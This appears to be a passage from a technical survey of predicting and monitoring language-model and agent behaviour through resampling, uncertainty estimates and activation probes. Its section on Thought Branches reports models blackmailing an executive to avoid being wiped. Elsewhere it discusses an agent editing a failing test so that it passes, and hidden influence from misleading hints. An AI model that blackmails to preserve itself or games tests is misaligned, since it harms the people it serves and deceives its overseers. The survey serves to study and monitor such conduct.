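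*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* had already tracked how the likely outcome changes from one token of a text to the next. At each position in an answer from GPT-3.5, the researchers took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 completions from each. A second model reduced each completion to its final answer. For a question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the model began to write the name Mia Sara. Almost every completion from that point ended with Mia Sara. If the model had written "Robin" as the next token, the outcomes would have been completely different. Confidence in the final answer was only about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last.

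The researchers then ran a statistical test for abrupt changes on 30 answers from each of seven tasks. It found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a letter-joining puzzle, 43% on MMLU, 7% on story writing and none on a coin-flip task. Even in the story task, the model had to use one of two endings that the researchers supplied, so the outcomes still came from a list. The researchers suggest using embeddings for tasks with no such list, but did not test this. Analysing each answer took about a million tokens.

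Bogdan and colleagues resampled at sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence produced more than 14,000 for a typical trace. They considered the model settled on an answer once more than 98% of continuations gave it.

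Their main question was which sentences change the outcome. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two outcome distributions $p$ and $q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when the distributions are identical. In forced answers, sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect. In full continuations, planning and backtracking sentences did. This makes sense if a plan makes the later calculations almost inevitable, like the subtraction in the pen example.

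Sampling a replacement for a sentence often produces a paraphrase, which reveals little about the original sentence's effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only continuations in which the replacement's embedding differed enough from the original's. Their method compares the meaning of reasoning steps, even though the final answers are numbers that don't need to be grouped by meaning.

### Deciding which endings are the same

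When outputs are longer, the result can depend on which parts are compared. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) sampled many answers to a question, clustered them, and returned the most central answer in the largest cluster. For mathematics, they compared only the final results, since two correct solutions may share no intermediate steps. For advice, explanations and stories, they compared embeddings of the whole response.

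The method also needs a threshold for how similar two answers must be to share a cluster. A fixed threshold that suits one question may be too strict or too loose for another, so the method sets one for each question. It repeatedly merges the closest clusters, records the distance at each merge, and keeps the clusters from just before the largest jump in distance.

On 120 open-ended prompts, the median share of answers in the largest cluster was 97% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, and 38% for the same model before that training. Nearly all of the trained model's 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed mainly in the considerations they listed. Choosing an answer from the largest cluster therefore helped little on open-ended prompts, raising scores by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, but it raised accuracy on 200 mathematics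 problems by 8.5 percentage points.

A share of 97% could mean that the model has settled on the content of its answer or only on the phrasing. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that answers with a common template may differ in substance and still land in one cluster. Their text encoder also read only the first 384 tokens of each response, which truncated 42% of one model's answers and 46% of another's. Their main result didn't change when they used an encoder that read more text or a fixed threshold, but neither check removes the problem of shared templates. The problem could be worse for code, since two patches may look almost identical as text when one makes the parser skip empty lines and the other makes it reject them. Comparing the files changed, or the results of running the patched program, would be safer.

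A judge that sorts outputs into fixed categories can ignore differences in wording, but it may force an unexpected output into a category where it does not belong. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, keeps a separate category, "unexpressed", for language that matches none of the declared meanings. In an example about a patient, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under another prompt with the same information, the two phrases get 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the combined probability of urgent care is 0.60 both times. Another 0.05 goes to responses outside the declared categories.

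This makes errors easier to locate. Putting "immediate escalation" under routine care would be a grouping error. A large unexpressed share means the categories leave too much out. If the grouping and the categories are both sound but the probabilities still don't match the reference values, the calibration is wrong. Discarding the unexpressed share and rescaling the rest to sum to one would hide gaps in the categories and magnify errors in the remaining probabilities. Dixon's reference values describe the state of the patient or the market, whereas a readout would need to be calibrated against what the model eventually does.

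In the failing-test example, suppose the model had pinned an older library instead of asking the user in one of the three continuations where it asked. A judge limited to the original three categories might call this a parser fix, because the test now passes. With an extra category for anything else, the counts are 11, 6, 2 and 1, and the supervisor can read the one continuation in it.

### Endings that the sample misses

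Even perfect grouping cannot reveal an outcome that never appeared in the sample. The chance that $N$ continuations all miss an outcome of probability $p$ is $(1-p)^N$, which is about 36% for a 5% outcome with 20 continuations and about 37% for a 1% outcome with 100. If an action is absent from 20 continuations, its probability could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, or about 3% if it is absent from 100.

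The estimated shares of the outcomes that do appear are also noisy, as they are with a fixed list. For example, the 6 edits to the test give an estimate of 30%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of all outcomes not yet seen. If $f_1$ is the number of clusters that contain exactly one continuation, the estimate is

$$\hat M=\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

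To see why, we can set one continuation aside and check whether its outcome appears among the rest. It is missing only if that continuation was alone in its cluster. If we repeat this for every continuation, the outcome is missing in a fraction $f_1/N$ of cases, which approximates how often a new continuation would bring a new outcome. For counts of 11, 6, 2 and 1, the estimate is 5%. For the original 11, 6 and 3 it is zero, but this does not show that every possible outcome has appeared, because 20 continuations could easily miss one with a 5% chance.

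*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee on the error of this estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$|M-\hat M|\le \frac1N+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}},$$

where $M$ is the true unseen probability. At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is greater than 1 for 20 samples and therefore tells us nothing. It is 0.52 for 100 samples, and reaches 0.1 only at about 2,600. Typical errors are much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover every possible distribution. Still, a Good–Turing estimate from 20 continuations is better used as a warning than as a measurement.

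The total probability of unseen outcomes is also different from the number of them. A missing 5% might belong to one alternative plan or be spread across fifty very rare ones. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) makes this distinction.

The same correction can improve estimates of entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual count-based estimate is too low, because it leaves out unseen meanings. One remedy, the Chao–Shen estimator, comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. It uses $\hat C=1-f_1/N$, the estimated probability of the outcomes already seen:

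$$\hat H_{\mathrm{CS}}=-\sum_i\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\log(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^N}.$$

Multiplying by $\hat C$ leaves some probability for unseen outcomes. The denominator is the chance that outcome $i$ appears at least once in the sample. Dividing by it gives rare outcomes more weight, because the sample has probably missed others like them. For counts of 11, 6, 2 and 1, this raises the effective number of outcomes from 2.9 to 3.3.

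McCabe and colleagues tested the estimators with 10 answers per question, using an estimate from 100 answers as the reference. On biomedical questions, many of which have several acceptable answers, the mean squared error for one model was 1.79 with plain counts and 1.10 with Chao–Shen. Their own variant, which also uses the similarity between answers, reduced it to 0.69. On questions with a single correct answer, the same model's error started at 0.09 and fell to 0.06. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), which develops a similar correction, reports the largest gains at the smallest sample sizes.

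These corrections estimate how much is missing but cannot identify it. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how missing answers limit conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers meant to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The method ranks clusters by size and uses questions with known answers to decide how many to include. If no sampled cluster contains the correct answer, the set will miss it even if it includes every cluster. Azizi calls a question "matchable" if some sampled cluster contains its correct answer. If only 40% of questions are matchable, the success rate cannot exceed 40%.

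Azizi trained a classifier to predict matchability from the question alone. The prediction sets contained the correct answer for 74% of the questions the classifier judged matchable, compared with 65% of all questions. Forecasts of a model's own outcome have a similar limit. If they are restricted to the sampled clusters, they will fail whenever the model does something that was not in the sample.

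### Resampling a model that considers blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to study a decision with no fixed answers. It adapted a scenario from Lynch and colleagues in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm. The company emails reveal that the new technology chief, Kyle, will have Alex wiped at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The model is free to send any email.

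The study covered four open-weight reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, one based on Llama, and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini then judged which category best described each response. From most to least severe, the categories were explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception or social engineering, professional appeal, and acceptance.

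The judge's instructions settle many borderline cases. A threat is explicit only if the model clearly presents itself as the one who will expose Kyle. Advising a colleague on how to use the affair against Kyle counts as whistleblowing, which ranks as less severe than a veiled threat. A researcher interested in coercion might reasonably group these cases differently and get a different outcome distribution from the same emails.

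Macar and colleagues tested whether statements such as "My primary goal is survival" lead a model to blackmail. Removing such a sentence once is a weak test, since the model may express the same idea a few lines later. They therefore resampled repeatedly, each time from the sentence most similar to the one they had removed, until the idea stopped returning. They call the number of rounds the sentence's "resilience". They compared the original outcomes with those of continuations in which nothing similar appeared later.

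Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category. The outcome distribution without them diverged from the original by only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the choice were evenly split between two outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Two batches of 100 continuations from the same even split would differ by about 0.01 by chance, so an effect this small can't be distinguished from none. Inserting extra self-preservation statements also had almost no effect. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair, had a larger effect.

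This is good evidence that the sentences themselves have little effect in this scenario. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model could be influenced by the prospect of being wiped without writing about it. Macar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result suggestive, not definitive. The large effect of planning sentences may also be partly due to the method, because a trace that contains no blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the plan to be absent.

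In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues compared ways of adding a sentence that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from a different model, or taken from another trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning. They then recorded whether the text just after the inserted sentence ignored it, acknowledged it, or changed the plan.

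| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The models ignored resampled sentences much less often than off-policy ones, but in the blackmail scenario both kinds led to immediate plan changes at similar rates. The final outcomes differed far more. Off-policy sentences had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while some resampled ones eliminated it. Perhaps the models tended to return to their original plan after an off-policy sentence. Resampling may also have had an advantage because it works only at points where the model sometimes expresses the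 desired doubt unprompted, and at those points the model may already be less committed to its plan.

Macar and colleagues also found decisions that built up with no clear turning point. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. On 40 questions, the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each of these, they took a trace that had followed the hint without mentioning it. They removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations. As they kept more sentences, the share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, unlike the sudden switch to Mia Sara. A monitor looking for one decisive false step might therefore find none.

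Resampling every sentence takes so much computation that Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. To study how a model decides whether to interview a job applicant, they used a design that needs less computation. They generated 500 traces for each version of an application, sampled just one continuation from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences across traces and averaged their effects. A single continuation gives almost no information about its prefix, but they found from the averages, for example, that calling an applicant overqualified made a rejection more likely. A supervisor judging one agent on one occasion can't average across traces in this way.

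### Predicting the spread from activations

*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations at a single token, so using the probe requires no sampling. To make the training data, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, computed their semantic entropy, and labelled it high or low. They chose the threshold that kept the values within each group as close together as possible. The labelling doesn't require the correct answers, because it depends only on how much the sampled answers vary in meaning.

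The probes separated high from low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions, when they read activations near the end of a short answer. They did only slightly worse when they read activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. Some of the best results may come from probes simply detecting the type of question, because one set of biomedical questions includes many that call for a yes or no, and these produce fewer distinct answers.

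Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. Adding to each trivia question a passage that contained its answer raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, though its training data had included no such passages.

Semantic entropy probes can also help detect wrong answers. On types of question absent from their training data, they beat probes trained directly on correctness by 8 to 11 AUROC points for three small models. They did not match methods that sample ten more answers each time.

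Like entropy itself, such a probe measures how spread out the outcomes are, not what they are. Even a perfect probe would give the same reading if the counts were swapped, with 6 parser patches and 11 test edits. It could help decide when sampling is worth the computation, but it could miss an agent that is certain to edit the test, since that agent's entropy would be low. The published probes were trained on questions and finished answers, so using them partway through a reasoning trace would require new training data and new evaluations.

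### Repeated steps within one trace

Another method compares the steps of a single trace with one another, which requires no extra continuations. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to stop models that keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. In the five models studied, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. The paper's system, PUMA, uses a small text encoder trained to distinguish steps that make progress from steps that only repeat or rephrase earlier ones.

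PUMA takes its idea from semantic entropy, which is low when separate continuations reach the same outcome. PUMA's similarity score instead compares consecutive steps, and is high when the latest step resembles the one before it. An agent that rereads the failing test three times will produce similar steps and may still be undecided. Another agent may be certain to patch the parser, yet write quite different steps about documentation, style and edge cases.

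PUMA therefore treats repetition only as a reason to check the answer. When a step resembles the previous one closely enough, the system forces a trial answer, then forces another at the next repeated step. It stops the model only if the two answers agree, the model gave the first answer's tokens an average probability above 0.98, and that average has not dropped by more than 0.03.

Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens without lowering average accuracy. In more detailed tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, it saved 35.6% with 60.2% accuracy. Removing the confidence requirement raised the saving to 55.3% but lowered accuracy to 53.7%. Removing the requirement that the answers agree lowered accuracy to 57.3%. Checking for an answer after every step, instead of using repetition to decide when to check, lowered accuracy to 56.1% and more than tripled the number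 of trial answers.

PUMA also has a fallback for long traces that keep repeating themselves but never pass the full check. After at least 50 steps, it stops the model if there is a run of repeated steps and some trial answer has reached a confidence of 0.8. In the three models that Min and colleagues analysed, 53% to 68% of these stops came in traces where the answer was wrong both at that point and when the model ran to the end.

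## Probes that decode the next tool or move from activations

Sampling continuations means running the agent many times from the same point. A probe avoids this because it uses activations that the model has to compute anyway. In return, someone must name the possible outcomes before training it. For a list of actions $\mathcal A$, a typical probe computes

$$P(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_a\cdot h+b_a}}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal A}e^{w_{a'}\cdot h+b_{a'}}},$$

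where $h$ is the activation vector and training sets the weights $w_a$ and the offset $b_a$ for each action. The probabilities add up to one over the list, even if the failing-test agent is about to do something unlisted, such as pinning an older library. The probe replaces the open question of what the agent will do with a closed one that the investigator wrote.

Action probes, like probes for multiple-choice answers, choose from a closed list. In multiple choice, each letter stands for a complete answer, but an action probe's label usually covers only part of the action, such as the tool's name or whether the model will call a tool at all. A probe can therefore predict its label perfectly and still miss what a supervisor wants to know.

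### Building a probe and checking it

1. Choose the token at which to read the activations. At the end of the prompt, the model has written nothing yet. Just before a tool's name, it has already begun a call, and only the choice of tool remains open.
2. Choose the label. It can be the tool the model goes on to call, the tool in a benchmark's answer key, or a later outcome such as failure of the whole task.
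3. Collect activations from many examples and train the probe, usually a logistic regression.
4. Test it on tasks that were absent from training. Steps from one agent run share most of their text, so a probe that has seen some of them may recognise the run instead of the action.
5. Compare its accuracy with that of simpler predictors.

Each comparison tests a different explanation of a high score. Training a second probe on randomly shuffled labels shows how well a probe with thousands of inputs can do by chance. Always guessing the most common action shows how much accuracy comes from an uneven mix of actions. A classifier that sees only the text is the most demanding comparison, because it shows whether the activations add anything to what an observer could already read.

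*ParaScopes* (2025), which tries to decode a model's next paragraph from its activations, states the general requirement that if the activations contain information about a plan, a decoder that reads them should outperform baselines with no access to them. If a probe only matches a text classifier, its accuracy isn't evidence that the model has made a decision, though the model may still have made one.

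### Whether the task needs a tool

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a probe to predict whether a model needs a tool for a task. To get the labels, they made each model answer without tools and marked a task as needing one if the model failed. The tasks come from 15 environments, such as arithmetic, factual lookup and tracing what a program prints, each with easy, medium and hard versions. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations of all layers at the last token of the prompt. After training on 900 tasks, it predicted the labels of 2,250 others with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models.

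The prompt alone might predict many of these labels. Across the whole benchmark, which includes some multi-step tasks, the models solved an average of 69.4% of easy tasks and 15.5% of hard ones without tools. Telling small sums from trillion-scale multiplications could therefore be enough to predict the labels fairly well. To check this, Sun and colleagues also computed the AUROC within each difficulty level and got 0.83 to 0.96, so the probe does more than detect the level. It might still be detecting the environment, since a model may fail at nearly every task in one environment and few in another.

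Another test provides evidence against this. They trained the probe on three of the five environments in each category and used it to steer tool use in all five. The trade-off between accuracy and number of calls stayed close to the original. However, the test included the training environments, which made it easier than a test on new environments alone.

Needing a tool is also different from being about to call one. With no instruction about how often to use tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 tasks. The smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. A probe that predicted need perfectly would often be wrong about what these models did next. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need tools but fail to act on this knowledge. More cautiously, the activations may contain features of the task that are associated with failure, whether or not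 the model uses them to judge its own ability. The probe is useful either way. When Sun and colleagues used it to choose an opening sentence for the model's reply, saying whether the model needed a tool, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict whether the model needs a tool and another to predict whether it calls one. It scores them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for guessing. The probe for calling scored at least 0.4 across most layers and token positions, on both arithmetic and factual questions, and worked best in late layers and near the last tokens. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) also predicts whether the model will call a tool, both before and during reasoning.

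Models may overuse tools because calling one is their default. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds a direction in the activations that controls whether a model calls a tool, and this direction generalizes across tools, subject areas and phrasings of a request. According to the paper, the long instructions surrounding a request already incline the model to call a tool, and the meaning of the request can suppress this inclination. If so, a probe for whether a tool is needed and a probe for whether the model will call one would disagree whenever the suppression is too weak to prevent an unneeded call.

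### Need and risk in sparse features

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes for tool need and for risk on the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text, so that people can inspect what activates each one. The training data were recorded agent runs from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset. The need label records whether the next step in the run is a tool call. Keywords determine the risk label. Looking something up is low risk, creating or writing something is medium, and logging in, sending messages outside or running dangerous commands is high.

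Tatsat and Shater also applied the need probe, without retraining it, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool calls. The last column of the table gives the score for always choosing the most common label. These figures are calculated from the counts and error rates they report.

| Label and dataset | Model | Probe accuracy | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
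| Need, Nemotron | GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3% | 51.5% |
| Need, Nemotron | Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 50.9% |
| Risk, Nemotron | GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Risk, Nemotron | Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 86.7% |
| Need, BFCL | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.7% | about 88% |
| Need, BFCL | Gemma 3 27B | 77.7% | about 88% |

The probe for need clearly beats the constant guess on Nemotron, but not on BFCL, where most steps need a tool. The accuracies for risk are high mainly because most actions are low-risk. Still, the GPT-OSS probe identified 49 of 69 high-risk actions, while a constant guess of "low" would have found none. It was weaker on medium-risk actions, identifying 24 of 42.

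The features suggest that much of the signal comes from the subject of the conversation, which an observer could see in the text. Numbers, measurements and formal language activate the features most useful for predicting need. In Gemma, passwords, logins and account security activate those most useful for predicting risk.

When GPT-OSS ran on held-out Nemotron tasks, it skipped 34.2% of the calls it should have made. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these omissions, close to the 74% it flagged among all steps that needed a tool. If the probe had been decoding the model's intention, it would have flagged far fewer of the skipped calls. It seems to measure whether a step needs a tool almost independently of what the model is going to do, which makes it useful for catching omissions but a poor guide to the next action.

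Tatsat and Shater also set the most useful features to zero. Removing ten of them reversed 4 of 10 predictions of the GPT-OSS probe, while removing 200 reversed only 1 of 10 for Gemma. They point out that the experiment shows which features the probe depends on, not which ones the model uses to decide. On Nemotron, probes on the raw activations predicted both labels better than probes on the sparse features, but they prefer the sparse features because an auditor can inspect them.

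### Which tool the model will choose

Wu and colleagues start with a simpler readout than a trained classifier. For each tool $t$, they take two or three example requests and average the activations at the last token of the prompt:

$$\bar h_t=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_t^{(j)}.$$

The result is called a tool vector. For a new request, the readout picks the tool whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the new activations. The prompt contains the start of a tool call, up to the quotation mark that opens the tool's name, so the readout is only one token ahead of the name and cannot predict whether the model would have made a call.

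The success of a text encoder given only the request suggests that this readout partly reflects the request instead of the model's choice. Two other results on BFCL also suggest this. A version of Gemma 3 4B without instruction training wrote the correct tool name 3% of the time, but the readout recovered the correct tool from its activations 75% of the time. The instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B wrote the correct name 90% of the time, but the readout recovered it only 53% of the time.

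A harder test uses tools that all concern one topic. In the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, an agent has 14 tools for tasks such as finding, changing and cancelling reservations. Wu and colleagues recorded activations just before each tool name in real multi-turn runs and trained a logistic regression on them to predict which tool came next. They kept only tools that a model had called at least ten times, which left five to nine of the 14, depending on the model. Across five models, accuracy ranged from 61% with eight tools to 89% with five tools.

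Always guessing the most frequent tool would have scored at most 27% to 57%, depending on the model, and the probe did at least 32 points better on every model. With shuffled labels, it scored 8% to 25%. To check whether the probe was just recognising tool names in the prompt, Wu and colleagues replaced the names with arbitrary tags, assigned in two different ways, and a probe trained on one assignment worked about as well on the other. None of these controls measures how well a classifier could predict the next tool from the conversation alone. For example, if a customer has just supplied a reservation number, the next call is probably a lookup. Wu and colleagues also split the data by tool, which does not by itself prevent calls from the same conversation from appearing in both the training and test sets.

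Another experiment gives better evidence that the activations reflect more than the request. Wu and colleagues removed from the list the tool that a request called for. In 35 of 45 cases across three models, the model then named another tool on the list. Final-layer activations recorded after the deletion predicted this replacement in 22 of these cases, while those recorded before the deletion did so in 7. The request's topic cannot explain the difference, because the request was the same both times.

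### Switching the tool

Tool vectors can also change the choice. To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of the difference between their vectors to the activations at the last token of the prompt:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha(\bar h_b-\bar h_a).$$

In the main experiment, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the change is made in the last layer. The 15 invented tools give 210 ordered pairs. Each of eight models wrote the target tool's name in 56% to 78% of pairs with the change, and in at most 1% without it. In the models where Wu and colleagues tried random vectors of the same length, these switched the tool in at most 3 of the 210 pairs.

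In the last layer, however, the change might only raise the score of the first token of the target's name. The failures fit this explanation. Four of the tools have names beginning with "get", and none of the eight models switched from one of these to another. For this reason, only 165 of the 210 pairs were reachable.

Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that directly raises the scores of tool names, then rescaled the rest to the original length. In selected middle layers of three models, 92% to 100% of the tool switches remained, compared with at most 2 of 210 in the last layer. So part of the tool choice happens before the model produces a name.

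The method worked less well with real tools. On 15 programming interfaces in five subject areas, it nearly always moved the call to the right area, but reached the exact target in only 23% to 37% of pairs. It never switched the call between two interfaces in the same area, or between nearly synonymous tools, such as one for sending an email and one for sending a message. A supervisor may care most about such pairs, because the wrong call can look plausible.

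In multi-turn runs, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's tool choice with the readout's rather than steering the model. They did this on 20 airline tasks, whenever the nearest tool vector was for a different tool and the arguments could be made to fit. Across five models, the effect on task success ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 5. With so few tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant, but the result gives no reason to trust the readout over the model's own choice.

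Disagreement may be more useful as a warning. Calls on BFCL were more likely to be wrong when the two closest tool vectors were almost equally similar to the request. The gap between the two similarities predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the full tool names did about as well, but took over 100 milliseconds longer per call. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so both estimates are imprecise.

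### From a tool's name to its effect

A tool's name may reveal little about the purpose of calling it, as the arguments written after a switch show. When Wu and colleagues switched a request about the weather in Tokyo to the search tool, Gemma 3 4B searched for "weather in Tokyo", which still serves the user. When they switched a request to translate "hello" into French to the music tool, the arguments specified a song called "hello". These arguments fit the tool, but the call no longer served the request. Supplying the target tool's name directly produced similar arguments, so the name alone may account for them. An attempt to change an argument from Tokyo to Paris while keeping the same tool failed in all 30 trials.

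In the failing-test example, fixing the parser and editing the test both need a file-editing tool, and may use the same one. The risk label from Tatsat and Shater would probably also be the same, because both actions write to a file. Perfect probes for tool need, tool choice and risk would then give identical readings whether the agent was about to fix the parser or edit the test.

A supervisor would have to train a probe on the distinction itself, for example with "edits a test" as a label. The file-overwrite probe partly does this, since its labels record whether a command changed existing files. But someone has to think of each kind of effect in advance, and rare effects leave few examples to train on. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes the labels for need finer by specifying which capabilities a request requires. These labels describe the task better but still don't identify what the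 agent is trying to achieve.

### Several moves ahead

All the probes described so far predict a single step. Before studying agents, researchers had looked further ahead in ordinary text. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* found that activations at the prompt predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, the choice of a character in a story, or the final answer to a multiple-choice question. Only the last of these is a complete answer, since the others, like a tool's name, are features of a much larger output. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports weaker results for the steps in between. It tested predictions of each of the next eight tokens in a reasoning trace, and the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time only for the first two. That was in a model trained for the tasks, and accuracy was much lower in ordinary models.

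Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, decoded sequences of moves. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, sees a text map of a grid with walls and has to reach a goal square by moving up, down, left or right, one move at a time. They recorded activations at three tokens just before the model began to reason and three just after it finished, and trained a small network to predict the model's next ten moves from these activations.

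The network predicts all ten moves at once. If it predicted them one after another, it could build a sensible route from its own earlier guesses, for example by continuing in a straight line, even if the activations contained only the first move. For a sequence of $N$ moves, the score is the share of runs in which every one of the first $N$ predictions is correct:

$$\text{accuracy}(N)=P(\hat a_1=a_1,\ldots,\hat a_N=a_N).$$

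Guessing at random gives $0.25^N$, which is 25% for one move and 0.1% for five.

The best-performing network predicted the first move with 41.5% accuracy from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it. The activations after reasoning also gave higher accuracy for sequences of up to four moves, but for five moves the activations before reasoning did better, at 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the information about the next move clearer but weakens the information about the longer route.

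The evidence for this reversal is weak. With 300 test runs, an accuracy of 7.3% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The improvement for the first move also depends on how many layers the network has. A one-layer version scored 45.5% before reasoning and 50.6% after it, a gain of 5 points compared with 25 for the two-layer version. But a four-layer version did not consistently do better, which is some evidence that the networks were not solving the maze themselves.

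Random guessing is a weak baseline here because the prompt contains the whole map. Suppose the grid is open and the goal lies down and to the right. Someone who chose randomly between those two directions, knowing nothing about the agent's plan, would match the agent's first move about half the time and its first five moves about 3% of the time. Before reasoning, the network predicted the first move less accurately than this.

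The same experiments also allow a stricter comparison. In the densest mazes only one route leads to the goal, so each step has one best move, and the agent made it 66.6% of the time. A route planner given only the map would therefore have predicted the agent's moves in those mazes about as well as the network predicted first moves after reasoning across all the grids. The two figures cover different mixtures of grids and moves, but they show how much can be predicted without activations. After reasoning, the model's own output probabilities are an even better predictor, because the probability of its next move is then close to 1.

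Arghal and colleagues also decoded the map from the activations and checked whether the agent's moves were optimal on it. On average, 82.5% were, compared with about 87% on the real map in the prompt, so the decoded map explained the moves slightly less well overall. It was more informative about mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the decoded one, as if the agent had misjudged where things were. Some of these matches must be accidental, because a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right.

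The researchers' first attempts to change the agent's moves by altering its activations mostly failed. Changes in a single layer, at the kind of token where the probes had worked, had no effect. The decoded plans may therefore reflect information that is present at those tokens but does not control the next move from there.

### Predicting failure

*Goal-Drift Probes* predicts three steps ahead, but it predicts whether the whole run will fail rather than which action the agent will take. The agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home described in text. The probe predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.989, far above baselines that used the agent's behaviour or shuffled labels.

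A failing agent tends to take more steps, so a probe could detect failure just from the number of steps taken so far. The probe's AUROC was still at least 0.939 in every layer after everything that linearly predicted the step number was removed from the activations. The AUROC averaged 0.99 on types of task absent from training, but fell to between 0.88 and 0.91 on newly collected runs. The lower range is probably a better guide to how the probe would perform in use.

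Different kinds of failure had similar directions in the activations, so the probe can detect that a run is going wrong without identifying the kind of failure. A failure label also depends on how the task defines success. If the failing-test agent makes the test pass by editing it, a benchmark that only runs the tests will record a success, and a probe trained on those records will learn to classify such runs as successful.

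## Making an agent state its next tool call early

A probe that predicts the next tool picks a name from a list and leaves out the arguments. To get the arguments too, one can copy the agent partway through its reasoning and make the copy write a tool call immediately. This forced answer can contain any file path, command or search query the model can write.

### Why the evidence comes from work on speed

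Most research on early tool calls aims to make agents faster. In three workloads that *SPORK* profiled, waiting for tools took 16% to 37% of the total time. If the surrounding software can predict the next call, it can run the tool while the model is still reasoning. If the prediction is wrong, the software discards the result and runs the call the agent actually made.

Nichols, Jekel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls*, work out how much time this can save. Suppose the agent takes time $G$ to write its call, the tool takes time $T$, the prediction takes time $g$, and a share $\alpha$ of predictions are right. The speedup is

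$$S=\frac{G+T}{\alpha\max(G,\,g+T)+(1-\alpha)(G+T)},$$

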